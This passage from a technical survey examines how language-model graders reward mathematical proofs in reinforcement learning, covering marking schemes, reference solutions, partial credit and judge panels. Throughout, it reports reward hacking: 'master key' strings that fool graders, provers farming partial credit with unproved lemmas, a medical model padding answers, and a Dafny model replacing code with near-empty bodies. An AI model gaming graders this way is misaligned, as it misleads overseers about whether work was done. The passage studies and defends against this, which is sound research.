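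He and colleagues also trained the grader on expert verdicts, which raised its agreement with human markers from 0.515 to 0.728 F1 (where 1 is perfect). In their examples, a model trained against the original grader ended a party invitation with repeated rewrites and comments on its own compliance, while a model trained against the improved grader did not.

### Requiring quoted evidence

The regrading by Wang, Shi and colleagues went further and asked for proof of each mark:

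1. The grader learns that claims of correctness alone earn nothing. For every content criterion that it considers met, it must copy out the supporting text.
2. A program checks the quotations. It removes the credit if the quotation is missing, is only a heading, or merely asks for an answer without giving one.
3. The program combines the remaining marks with the original weights.

On 4,096 responses, the grader's second reading lowered the average score from 0.830 to 0.422, and checking the quotations lowered it only slightly further, to 0.404. The new prompt both warned against empty claims and demanded quotations, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

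A version for GPT-4o-mini is stricter about the quotations. The grader sees numbered lines and must copy an exact piece of the line it cites, and a script compares the two. The grader may omit the quotation when it judges a property of the whole response. A proof grader would often need that exception, for example to confirm that a proof covers every case, and the mark would then have no quotation to support it.

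Qu and colleagues use a milder form of the idea for proofs. The prompt for QED-Nano's grader warns that language models often bluff. It tells the grader to find where the proof carries out each step of the marking scheme, explain the points it gives for that step, and take off marks for skipped or vague steps.

A quotation shows that a sentence is in the proof, but not that it is true or follows from what came before. Requiring quotations therefore helps catch missing content but does little against an invented lemma, which the grader can quote as easily as a true one. Wang, Shi and colleagues also applied their procedure after training, to responses that the ordinary grader had rewarded. A prover trained against the procedure from the start might learn to write sentences that look convincing when quoted.

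### Training the grader on contentless answers

Zhao and colleagues changed the grader itself, whereas the defences described so far change what it reads or how it must report. They drew a random sample of 20,000 from 160,000 graded answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote a worked solution to each sampled question, and they kept only the first sentence, which usually restates the task and solves nothing. They labelled these sentences as wrong, added them to the original data, and trained two Qwen2.5 models on the result. None of the ten master keys appeared in the added examples.

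The graders, called Master-RMs, accepted almost none of the keys. The smaller one accepted 0.1 percent on average across all five test sets, and its highest single rate was 2.9 percent. Its agreement with human verdicts was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, compared with 0.91 for a grader trained without the added examples.

That second grader also shows how much the added examples contributed. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6 percent of the master keys on average. Training on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone reduced this to 1.1 percent, though one key still succeeded 11.5 percent of the time. Most of the reduction therefore came from ordinary grading examples, and adding the contentless ones removed most of the remaining false acceptances.

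Such a repair covers the kinds of text in the examples and some others. Li, Wu and Liu tried their own strings on a Master-RM and found at least one that worked on 9.6 percent of the high-school problems, where the original ten keys had all failed. Zhao and colleagues note that they trained only on openings, and that phrases from the end of a solution, such as reports of a check, need separate study.

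Variety in the training examples seems to matter more than their number. Li, Wu and Liu sorted their strings into nine classes by how they appear to work, and trained Omni-Judge on a sample balanced across the classes. Its false-accept rate on strings from other model families fell from 30.4 to 10.0 percent, whereas training on an unbalanced sample from the same collection gave a rate of 32.3 percent. The judge trained on the balanced sample accepted 12.3 percent of 3,954 strings from a new search.

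They also tested the repair in reinforcement learning, with ten runs per condition and without giving the model any of the strings. With the original Qwen3-30B grader, training collapsed into false accepts in five runs on the high-school problems and three on the grade-school ones, but it never did with the hardened grader. This is the most direct evidence for any of these defences, although it covers only short answers and a single hardened grader.

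Blocking one known string is a much weaker defence. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs on hard problems with a rule that rejected one pattern outright, and in all four the model went on to exploit another. In three of the four, they had predicted the new pattern from its exposure. A team can measure exposure again after every repair, before starting the next run.

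## Should the grader see a reference solution and a marking scheme?

A grader given only the problem and the proof has to judge whether the argument is valid, often for a problem it cannot solve, and then decide how much credit an incomplete argument deserves. A reference solution, a known correct proof, makes the first task easier because the grader no longer has to find a solution itself. A marking scheme helps with the second task by listing the steps that earn points and the faults that lose them for that particular problem.

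Some teams give the grader both a reference solution and a marking scheme. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built an automatic grader for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. The grader is Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the problem, the proof, a reference solution and marking guidelines. The general guideline has only four levels: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly wrong attempt with some relevant results, and 0 for the rest. The grader's marks correlated well with those of experts, but Luong and colleagues still used expert marks for their main results. Studies that tested the two inputs separately suggest that the marking scheme provides most of the benefit and that adding a reference solution helps little.

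### The parts of a marking scheme

Qu and colleagues needed a marking scheme for each of the roughly 5,000 problems in QED-Nano's training corpus. One of these problems is to prove that the sequence defined by a₁ = 1 and aₙ₊₁ = d(aₙ) + c eventually repeats, where c is a fixed natural number and d(m) is the number of divisors of m.

A short proof starts from the inequality d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1, which gives aₙ₊₁ ≤ aₙ/2 + 1 + c. A term of at most 2c + 2 is therefore always followed by another term of at most 2c + 2. Since the sequence starts at 1, it never exceeds that bound, so some value must occur twice. Each term determines the next, so the sequence repeats from then on. The main entries of the scheme are:

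| Part of the scheme | What it covers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | States or proves the inequality for d(m) | 1 |
| Checkpoint | Derives a bound of the form aₙ₊₁ ≤ aₙ/2 + C | 2 |
| Checkpoint | Concludes that the sequence is bounded | 2 |
| Checkpoint | Shows that some value must occur twice | 1 |
| Checkpoint | Explains why this makes the sequence periodic | 1 |
| Zero-credit item | Claims that the sequence is bounded because d(n) < n | 0 |
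| Deduction | Uses d(n) ≤ √n for all n, which is false for small n | −1 |
| Cap | Proves boundedness but not that a value must recur | at most 5 in total |

The zero-credit item covers a tempting argument from d(n) < n. This inequality only shows that each term is less than the previous one plus c, so the sequence could still grow. The cap applies whatever the checkpoints add up to. For example, if a proof establishes the bound, asserts without explanation that some value recurs, and then correctly explains why recurrence implies periodicity, its checkpoints add up to 6 but its mark is 5.

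A language model usually writes the marking scheme from the official solution. Ma and colleagues developed instructions, later adapted by Qu and colleagues, that require the model to treat the official solution as correct, give at least four points to the main idea and at most three to routine work, and say which points can be added together. If there are several ways to solve the problem, the model writes a separate chain of checkpoints for each, and the grader counts only the highest-scoring chain. The grader may deduct points only for faults that affect the logic, and applies only the largest deduction.

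Two experts rated sample schemes from 0 to 3 while Ma and colleagues refined this procedure. They preferred the schemes written by Gemini 2.5 Pro to those by o3, and slightly preferred Gemini's schemes when its instructions had no worked example. In the last round, both experts gave 35 of the 36 schemes a 2 or a 3.

### Comparing the inputs on expert-marked proofs

Ma and colleagues then tested graders on ProofBench, their collection of 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, and experts who had the generated marking schemes marked all 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Two experts independently marked 41 percent of the proofs, and their marks differed by at most one point 87.5 percent of the time.

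The table gives each grader's mean absolute error, the average distance in points between its mark and the expert mark.

| Grader model | Neither input | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
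| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Every model did better with a reference solution than with neither, and much better with a marking scheme. DeepSeek-R1 with a scheme was more accurate than o3 without one. Only o3 did better with both than with the scheme alone.

Most of the improvement came from lower marks for bad proofs. On proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points, o3 without a reference solution or marking scheme gave 1.7 points too many on average. It gave 7 points to one proof of a 2022 Putnam problem and labeled it essentially correct. With both inputs, it found that a central inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. In 16 of the 20 cases where the two versions disagreed most, the proof was polished but contained a fundamental error.

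This matters especially at the start of training, when a small prover writes mostly worthless proofs. Ma and colleagues also collected expert marks for two such models, of four and eight billion parameters, which scored zero on about 70 percent of 36 problems. On their proofs, o3's error was 1.76 without a reference solution or marking scheme and 0.49 with both. DeepSeek-R1's error fell from 3.65 to 0.75.

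The test probably overstates how much a marking scheme helps, because the grader and the experts used the same one. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solution with a newly generated scheme, its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 with a scheme written by Gemini and to 1.20 with one written by o3. The error with the reference solution alone was 1.33, so the new schemes gave only between a third and a half of the original scheme's improvement. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgement while marking, which may have brought their marks closer to the graders'.

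Changing the workflow had less effect than changing the inputs. When the grader gave a pass/fail verdict with a list of errors before giving a mark, o4-mini's error fell from 1.37 to 1.25, but o3's rose from 0.96 to 1.07. Asking o3 to criticize its own assessment before deciding on a mark made little difference. The final design, ProofGrader, gives o3 both inputs and takes the median of five runs. Taking the median lowered the error to 0.93, from an average of 0.98 for a single run.

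### Where a scheme helped less

Mahdavi and colleagues got more mixed results with pass/fail grading in their study of generative verifiers. They took the majority of five verdicts and measured precision, the share of accepted proofs that are correct.

On the ProofBench proofs, a marking scheme raised Qwen3-30B's precision from 39 to 61 percent, but the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 91 to 85 percent. GPT-OSS-120B's precision rose from 74 to 80 percent, and the model rejected no more correct proofs than before. On 204 proofs from three 2025 competitions, however, Qwen3-30B's precision rose only from 23 to 24 percent, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 46 to 44 percent. Correct proofs were rarer in this set and came from stronger models, which may have made flawed proofs harder to distinguish from them.

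The general instructions mattered more on these proofs. A prompt that allows a pass only if every step is rigorously justified raised GPT-OSS-120B's precision to 94 percent, but the model then accepted fewer than half of the correct proofs.

The two studies also disagree about choosing the best of several proofs, where over-marking one proof can lead the grader to choose it. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. The proofs that ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14 points, close to the 4.62 of a perfect choice, and o3 chose considerably worse proofs when it had neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme. Mahdavi and colleagues repeated the selection with GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B and found no benefit from either input, and Qwen3-235B did worse with them. With only 29 problems, though, one problem changes the success rate by 3.4 percentage points.

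### Measuring what matters to the prover

Mean absolute error treats a grader that is always one point too generous as inaccurate. In GRPO this generosity does no harm, because subtracting the group mean cancels any constant added to every reward. Qu and colleagues therefore compared advantages when they selected QED-Nano's grader:

error = average of |advantage from the grader's marks − advantage from the reference marks|

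Suppose four attempts at one problem deserve 0, 1, 1 and 6 points.

| | Marks | Advantages | Mean absolute error | Advantage-based error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct marks | 0, 1, 1, 6 | −2, −1, −1, +4 | – | – |
| Grader A | 1, 2, 2, 7 | −2, −1, −1, +4 | 1 | 0 |
| Grader B | 0, 1, 5, 6 | −3, −2, +2, +3 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both graders are one point off on average. Training with grader A would proceed exactly as with correct marks, but grader B would turn the penalty for a bad proof into a reward. However, the measure would show no error for a grader that gave 7 points to every attempt at a problem on which all attempts deserve 0. The prover learns nothing from a group with identical marks, so these marks do no direct damage, but they inflate the reward curve.

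The first test used 438 solutions to 22 problems from MathArena, a site that publishes human marks for models' solutions to competition problems. GPT-OSS-20B marked the solutions using five prompts, all of which included a marking scheme.

| Prompt | Advantage-based error |
|---|---|
| ProofBench, strict | 1.21 |
| Step-by-step search for errors and gaps | 1.36 |
| ProofBench, advisory | 1.43 |
| Simple | 1.56 |
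| Step-by-step scoring with a warning about bluffing | 1.57 |

The advisory prompt presents the marking scheme as guidance, while the strict prompt requires the grader to follow it. Qu and colleagues chose the strict prompt for their grader. The prompt with the warning about bluffing was a candidate they did not choose.

In a second test they sampled 60 training problems, with four solutions to each, and compared three graders using the strict prompt. This time the reference marks came from Gemini 3 Pro, not from people. Adding a reference solution increased the error of every grader:

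| Grader | Scheme only | Scheme and reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning | 1.16 | 1.24 |

They left the reference out and chose the first grader, which was nearly as accurate as the others and much cheaper to run.

### Why a reference solution helped o3 but not QED-Nano's grader

Differences in prompt wording explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and ProofBench, where the best grader had both inputs. ProofBench's prompt for the scheme alone told the grader to follow the scheme exactly, whereas its prompt for both inputs was advisory, so the comparison changed both the inputs and the strictness of the prompt. Ma and colleagues also tried a strict prompt with both inputs on three models, so the two changes can be separated. The table gives the mean absolute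 error, with the average over-marking (+) or under-marking (−) in brackets.

| Grader model | Scheme only, strict | Both inputs, strict | Both inputs, advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.07 (−0.38) | 1.10 (−0.30) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.23 (+0.32) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| o4-mini | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.27 (+0.40) | 1.37 (+0.76) |

With strict wording, adding the reference solution slightly increased the error of all three models, just as Qu and colleagues found. The increases are smaller than the statistical uncertainty, but nothing here suggests that the reference helps. Changing the wording from strict to advisory then raised the marks all three gave. This corrected o3, which had been too harsh, but made the other two even more lenient. Even o3's improvement might look smaller under an advantage-based measure, which would ignore any shift common to all attempts at a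 problem.

The reference solution may add so little because the marking scheme already contains its main steps. A second long proof in the input could also distract a small grader, though neither study tested this. Qu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro's marks as the standard in their second test, so a grader that disagreed with Gemini may sometimes have been right.

### Proofs that take another route

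The main objection to both inputs is that they may lead the grader to penalize a correct proof for using a different method. Another of QED-Nano's training problems shows how this could happen. It asks how many pairs of lattice paths never meet, where one path runs from (0, 0) to (4, 4), the other from (2, 0) to (6, 4), and each step goes up or right. The marking scheme follows a classic argument that swaps the ends of two paths at their first meeting point, which gives 70² − 210 × 15 = 1,750.

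A solver could also get 1,750 by filling in a table of counts, one diagonal at a time. That would be a valid proof, but it would not include the swap, 70² or 210 × 15. A grader that applied the scheme literally would give it one point out of seven, for the answer.

In this case, the advisory prompt by Ma and colleagues gives mathematical validity priority over the marking scheme. If a proof uses another valid method, the grader must match its steps to the checkpoints that play the same logical role and award those points. It may not deduct points merely for different lemmas, a different order or a correct shortcut, and it may apply a listed deduction only if the proof contains that fault. The experts who marked ProofBench followed a similar policy.

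These rules made o3 more accurate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and GPT-OSS-20B all did better with strict prompts. A weaker model may use the freedom to accept something else in the proof as equivalent to a step that was never carried out.

Qu and colleagues' strict prompt is also less strict than its name suggests. They describe it as rejecting solutions that deviate from the scheme, but the grader must still put validity first and map other methods onto the checkpoints. The prompt differs mainly in leaving out the protection for shortcuts and different lemmas, and in requiring an automatic penalty for any omitted step of the scheme. These instructions contradict each other for the table of path counts.

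None of these studies reports how often a grader rejects correct proofs that use an unusual method. If such proofs are rare, a grader could misgrade nearly all of them and still have a low average error. In training, marks below the group's average would make the prover less likely to try that method.

One remedy is to compare each proof with a solution that resembles it. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, a different team from the one that studied generative verifiers, collected many solutions to each problem from an online forum. Gemini 2.5 Pro then worked in five steps:

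1. It sorts the reference solutions into groups by similarity.
2. It finds the group closest to the proof under review.
3. It breaks a solution from that group into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It writes a marking scheme by distributing seven points among them.
5. It looks for errors in the proof, including contradictions with the reference, and applies the scheme.

A program can store the results of the first, third and fourth steps, so only the matching and the marking have to run for each new proof.

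The team tested this on solutions from MathArena and on 90 solutions to problems from the IMO shortlist, the olympiad's pool of candidate problems. The figures are again mean absolute errors in points.

| Grader | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| No reference or scheme | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Matched reference, no scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Matched reference and scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| The same, with points for milestones reached | 1.26 | 1.20 |

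The scheme again accounts for most of the improvement. A milestone is an intermediate statement that the proof must establish in the same or an equivalent form, so milestones depend less on the exact route. Averaging several runs of the simple grader brought no consistent gain, so the improvement does not come just from more computation. *RefGrader* did not compare a matched reference with one chosen at random, so it does not show how much the matching itself protects unusual proofs.

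Anchoring can also make a grader too lenient. One scheme led GPT-5 mini to give full marks to an olympiad proof that deserved 1 point. Ma and colleagues found the same fault when they inspected 50 of the proofs that ProofGrader marked least accurately. Some had the sections and lemmas that the scheme led the grader to expect, and received high marks although their central claim was false. A prover can exploit this weakness without seeing the scheme, by learning the usual outline of an olympiad solution.

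### Errors in references and schemes

The scheme writer is told to treat the official solution as correct, so any error in that solution can pass into the scheme and then into the reward. Errors in the reference can affect *RefGrader* in another way, because it counts a contradiction with the reference as an error in the proof.

The risk is greater for solutions taken from forums, as many of QED-Nano's were. Qu and colleagues had GPT-5-Nano read each problem, the selected solution and the other posts about it. They removed an entry if the problem or solution was incomplete, if the solution skipped a large part of the argument or suggested that the problem was wrong, or if another user had pointed out a mistake. They do not report how many faulty solutions got through. They also asked the model to rate each problem's difficulty, but discarded those ratings as too noisy.

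A correct solution can still lead to a poor scheme. The experts judged about 85 percent of the schemes in ProofBench to be reasonable and of high quality. Their most serious complaint was that many schemes gave points for just stating a lemma or formula. The scheme for the divisor sequence does this too, giving its first point to a proof that "states or proves" the inequality. That point matters little if the proof goes on to use the inequality, but a prover that would otherwise score 0 could learn to collect such points by listing plausible lemmas.

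The experts also found that the generated schemes divided the marks among steps of the official solution even where another division would be fairer. For one problem from a 2024 olympiad, the human-written scheme gave partial marks according to how strong a bound the contestant had proved. The generated schemes gave partial marks for steps towards the official bound, so a contestant who proved a weaker bound by other means could get nothing.

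### Problems without a known solution

For a problem that nobody has solved, a reference solution and a marking scheme are not available in the usual way. The grader must work from the problem, the proof and general instructions, as the DeepSeekMath-V2 grader does. The closest evidence comes from the ProofBench problems on which o3 scored no more than 2 points when it tried to solve them. When o3 graded proofs of these problems without a reference or a scheme, it over-marked them by 1.4 points on average. False accepts also do the most damage in training when the problems are hard.

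A stronger model could write a reference solution, but someone would have to check it first. Even a correct reference does not always prevent false accepts. GPT-5 still accepted some of the 48 flawed olympiad proofs when Mahdavi and colleagues gave it reference solutions.

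## What does partial credit teach a model that is being trained?

A marking scheme lets a grader give points for an unfinished proof, but the training team still has to decide how much of that credit becomes reward. Three scales are common: binary marking, the three-level scale of DeepSeekMath-V2 (where the middle mark is for sound proofs with small faults), and the olympiad scale from 0 to 7. Only the olympiad scale gives credit for a few correct steps in a failed attempt.

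Partial credit is most useful on hard problems. If a prover solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts, a group of four attempts contains a complete proof only about 8 percent of the time, and a group of 16 about 28 percent. In the other groups, a faultless binary grader gives every attempt zero and the prover learns nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which collects practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends graded rewards because they still separate failed attempts by how close they came to a complete proof.

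### Two groups of four attempts

Suppose four attempts at a hard problem deserve 0, 0, 0 and 2 points out of 7. The mean is 0.5, so the partial proof gets an advantage of +1.5 and the others get −0.5 each. Training makes the partial proof more likely. Binary marking gives all four attempts zero, so the model learns nothing from them. The three-level scale has the same result if the 2-point proof has a fatal flaw, as it usually would.

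If the marks are instead 0, 0, 2 and 7, the mean is 2.25, so the complete proof gets +4.75 and the partial proof gets −0.25. Training then slightly discourages the same partial proof that it encouraged in the first group, because the complete proof raised the mean.

A nearly complete proof is harder to displace. The table shows the incomplete proof's advantage in each group, counting a binary pass as 7 points and the middle mark of the three-level scale as 3.5.

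| Marks in the group | Incomplete proof | 0 to 7 | Three-level | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 2 | 2 points | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 2, 7 | 2 points | −0.25 | −1.75 | −1.75 |
| 0, 0, 0, 6 | 6 points | +4.5 | +2.63 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 6, 7 | 6 points | +2.75 | +0.88 | −1.75 |

Whether a partial proof gets a positive advantage also depends on group size. If a group of G attempts contains c complete 7-point proofs, one partial proof worth m points and otherwise only zeros, the partial proof's advantage is positive when m > 7c/(G − 1). One complete proof therefore puts a 2-point proof below the mean in a group of four, but it takes five in a group of 16, the size used for QED-Nano.

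The original GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. When only one attempt in a group of G scores above zero, its advantage is therefore √(G − 1), or 1.73 in a group of four, whether it earned 1 point or 7. Shrinking the partial marks does not weaken their effect in such a group.

### When partial proofs hold a prover back

Rewarding partial work helps if it leads on to complete proofs. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show mathematically how it can trap a model instead. In the simplest case they analyze, the model gives each possible output a score, which determines its probability, and training raises that score at a rate equal to

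probability of the output × its advantage

Suppose a prover writes worthless attempts 79 percent of the time, a certain 2-point proof 20 percent of the time and a complete 7-point proof 1 percent of the time. The mean mark is 0.47. The prover's score for the partial proof rises at a rate of 0.20 × 1.53 = 0.31, and its score for the complete proof at 0.01 × 6.53 = 0.07. The prover therefore moves mainly towards the partial proof. Under binary marking, the complete proof would gain at almost the same rate, while the partial proof would lose slightly.

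Shang and colleagues prove that a model can get stuck producing mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. Rewarding those outputs below their true value can then speed up learning. In experiments with rule-based rewards, they also found that partial credit can hurt when the starting model is noticeably more likely to produce partly correct outputs than fully correct ones. This is true of most provers on olympiad problems.

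The theory assumes exact averages over all possible outputs, though, so even a proof that the model writes 1 percent of the time contributes to every update. In real training, 85 percent of groups of 16 outputs would not contain that proof, and the model would learn nothing from those groups under binary marking. The theory thus leaves out the main reason for giving partial credit.

### Choosing the best of several proofs

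The most direct evidence for grading proofs on a finer scale comes from using graders to select proofs. Ma and colleagues used ProofGrader to choose among 16 proofs per problem and compared it with a simple binary grader built on the same model, o3. The binary grader's choices averaged 2.48 points, against 4.14 for ProofGrader's and 4.62 for a perfect choice. ProofGrader closed 78 percent of the gap between the binary grader and a perfect choice. It also did better than two methods in which o3 compared the proofs in pairs.

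A binary grader has to choose at random among the proofs it accepts, or among all of them if it accepts none, so it cannot rank a 7-point proof above a 5-point one if it accepts both. But the scale does not account for the whole 1.66-point difference, because ProofGrader also had a marking scheme and a reference solution and took the median of five runs.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a proof for Problem 4 of the 2025 IMO, which an expert marked 6 out of 7. The 0-to-7 grader also gave it 6, finding the main argument correct apart from a minor arithmetic slip. The binary grader gave it 0, citing an incorrect inequality and a false auxiliary claim. The 0 is defensible if only complete proofs may pass, but as a reward it would give a nearly finished proof the same score as a blank page.

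Selection is an easier test of a grader than training, because the grader only has to put a good proof first and the proofs do not change in response to its marks. Giving 2 undeserved points to every attempt that lists plausible lemmas does no harm in selection as long as a better proof scores higher. In training, those 2 points may be the only reward in the group, and the next batch will contain more such lists. Ma and colleagues left training a prover with ProofGrader for future work.

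### Graded and binary rewards in training

No published experiment appears to have compared binary and graded marks by training the same prover of informal proofs on each. Qu and colleagues trained QED-Nano on marks from 0 to 7 because they expected these to give denser feedback than a pass or fail, but they did not report a binary run. Using 16 attempts per problem also reduced the need for partial credit, because only 2 to 3 percent of problems then had no successful attempt. If a successful attempt there means a complete proof, binary marking would have left few problems without a training signal.

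The closest comparison uses formal proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trained a prover with rewards for individual proof steps as well as for the finished proof. When only the finished proof was rewarded, the model improved slowly and levelled off at a relatively low success rate. Combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone. This supports partial credit in principle, but Lean had checked the steps, whereas a language-model grader can give points for a wrong step.

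*Beyond Binary* (2026) reports that in code generation, rewards based on how many tests a program passes have a built-in bias that misguides training, even when every part of the credit is reliable. Its remedy is to give the tests different weights. A marking scheme that splits the routine part of a proof into many small checkpoints could create a similar bias.

### How a prover could farm partial credit

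Farming means collecting marks for pieces that do not add up to a proof. The marking scheme that Ma and colleagues print for Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad makes this possible. The problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. The scheme gives 1 point for the setup or for a full proof of the simplest case, k = 1. It gives 2 points for a counting argument, 2 for deducing that a related polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients, and 2 for proving a general lemma about such polynomials. An attempt that proved the k = 1 case and the lemma could get 3 points without the counting argument or the deduction.

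A model may get even more credit for its effort by stating expected lemmas without proving them. The experts who reviewed the grading schemes complained about this weakness, but there is so far only an argument that a prover learns to exploit it.

The same is true of covering easy cases. The scheme above gives credit for covering one, but no published run shows a prover shifting towards them during training.

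Hedging between approaches also remains a theoretical concern. Under the instructions for writing these schemes, if a solver gives several distinct proofs, only the best one counts. This prevents an attempt from adding up points across proofs, but it doesn't penalize a second try. If each of two approaches has an independent 30 percent chance of earning 3 points, submitting one earns 0.9 points on average and submitting both earns 1.53. Contradictory claims can trigger a deduction, and ProofGrader sometimes graded more harshly than its instructions required. It gave a proof by DeepSeek-R1 almost no points because of an early mistake, although the model had then started again and found a valid argument. Such harshness would discourage both hedging and honest correction of mistakes.

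Researchers have documented the farming of partial credit in medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a reward that added up points for separate criteria. The model's score on criteria of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on held-out criteria written by physicians, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained model answered with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

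The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and regraded them. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed a similar decline to gaps in the criteria, but here changing only how the points were combined also changed the result.

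### A staged reward for verified programs

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a case closer to proof writing. Tan trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets its written specification. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled without errors but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Tampering with the specification also earned 0.

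In the first run, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Partial credit explains little of this increase, because programs that build but fail to verify can contribute at most 0.1 to the average. At least 53 percent of the programs must therefore have verified. Many did so easily, because some specifications were so weak that a program returning zero satisfied them.

Partial credit mattered more after Tan removed the weak tasks. The average reward then peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The final figure is the average staged reward, although the thesis's abstract calls it a verified pass rate of 9.7 percent. A model would have scored about the same if nearly all its programs had built but none had passed verification.

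A later run used a larger model, which could try each task up to four times and received the verifier's error messages between tries. Successes on later tries earned a smaller reward than success on the first. The share of attempts that built rose from about 5 to 67 percent, while the share that verified rose only from 1–2 percent to about 10 percent. The average reward per task ended at about 0.32, close to the 31.1 percent of tasks that the model solved within four tries. The average reward therefore reflected full success quite well here, probably because verifying earned a much larger reward than building.

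The model could still earn the small mark with nearly empty code. In 293 of the 558 logged training episodes that began with a failure, its later attempts shrank to almost nothing. In one, it first wrote a serious loop that built but that Dafny could not verify, then replaced it with a nearly empty body that also built. Both attempts earned 0.1 under Tan's rule.

Partial credit probably also helped the model learn. It first learned to follow the required output format, then to write programs that build, and then, more slowly, to write programs that verify. Tan credits the staged reward with making training possible in the first experiment.

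### Making incomplete work harder to farm

Marking schemes already contain some defences. The scheme for the polynomial problem gives no marks for merely stating theorems or working out specific examples. It also caps the mark at 5 if the lemma's proof is flawed and at 3 if the argument stops after the counting step.

Human olympiad schemes can be much stricter. Ma and colleagues reprint one for a problem about numbers that contain the digits 2, 0, 2, 3 in a row in every base from 4 to 10,000. It gives no points for handling base 4, for mentioning induction, or for a construction that works only for bases with no common factors. Three ideas earn 1 or 2 points each, but these points are not added together, so an attempt that misses the main difficulty gets at most 2. A complete solution gets 7, so a prover could gain little by collecting fragments of a proof.

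*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a related design in training. The design sorts the criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Improving on one criterion then raises the expected score in proportion to the chance that the answer meets the group's other criteria. For example, if a group has three independent criteria and the model meets each of the other two half the time, meeting the third earns the group's points only a quarter of the time.

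Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The full method also rewrites each group as a single description with a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The design should suit proofs, because their steps depend on each other at least as much as those of a medical consultation, but the study did not test it on proofs.

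Another defence is to give credit only for justified claims. QED-Nano's grading prompt explicitly requires this, but it also allows "conservative partial credit" for a plausible step with too little justification, and a prover could exploit that exception. In *MetaRubric* (2026), judges gave high scores on some criteria to empty assurances and generic advice even when the required content was missing. *What Broke & Why* recommends rewarding intermediate steps only where the grader can check each one independently. The quotation check by Wang and colleagues would help only with missing steps.

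A simpler option is to give the prover no reward for marks below a threshold, say 4. This removes the reward for scattered lemmas and easy cases but keeps it for the 6-point olympiad proof. However, the group with marks 0, 0, 0 and 2 again provides no training signal, because all four proofs get the same reward. The three-level scale already works much like this, since a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0 however many correct steps it contains.

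A team could also start with the full scale and raise the threshold once complete proofs are common enough to provide a signal without partial credit. Qu and colleagues suggest gradually tightening the penalties during training, but only as future work. The advantage formula does part of this automatically, because complete proofs raise the mean and push weaker ones below it. This doesn't happen on problems the prover never solves, where it gains most from farming partial credit. Tightening the scale would also immediately lower the reward curve, so the team would need a reference grader with a fixed scale to see whether the proofs were still improving.

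## How much do several judges add, and how should their verdicts be combined?

A grader can pass a proof on one run and fail it on the next. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-35B grade each proof in ProofBench three times, and all three verdicts agreed on only 76.8 percent of the proofs. A training team can therefore use a panel of judges, which may be different models, one model with different prompts, or repeated runs of one model with one prompt. The team then needs a rule for combining the verdicts into a single reward.

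### Mean, majority, minimum and unanimity

The mean rule averages the judges' marks, and the minimum rule takes the lowest. For pass/fail verdicts, the majority rule passes a proof if more than half of the judges pass it, and the unanimity rule passes it only if all of them do. Thresholds such as 14 of 16 fall between these two. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the minimum rule and the unanimity rule are the same.

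Suppose three judges give one proof 5, 5 and 5 points out of 7, and give another 7, 7 and 1 because only the third judge considers one of its lemmas false. Both proofs have a mean of 5, but their minimums are 5 and 1. The minimum is the better mark if the third judge is right, but if that judge has misread the lemma, a correct proof loses six points.

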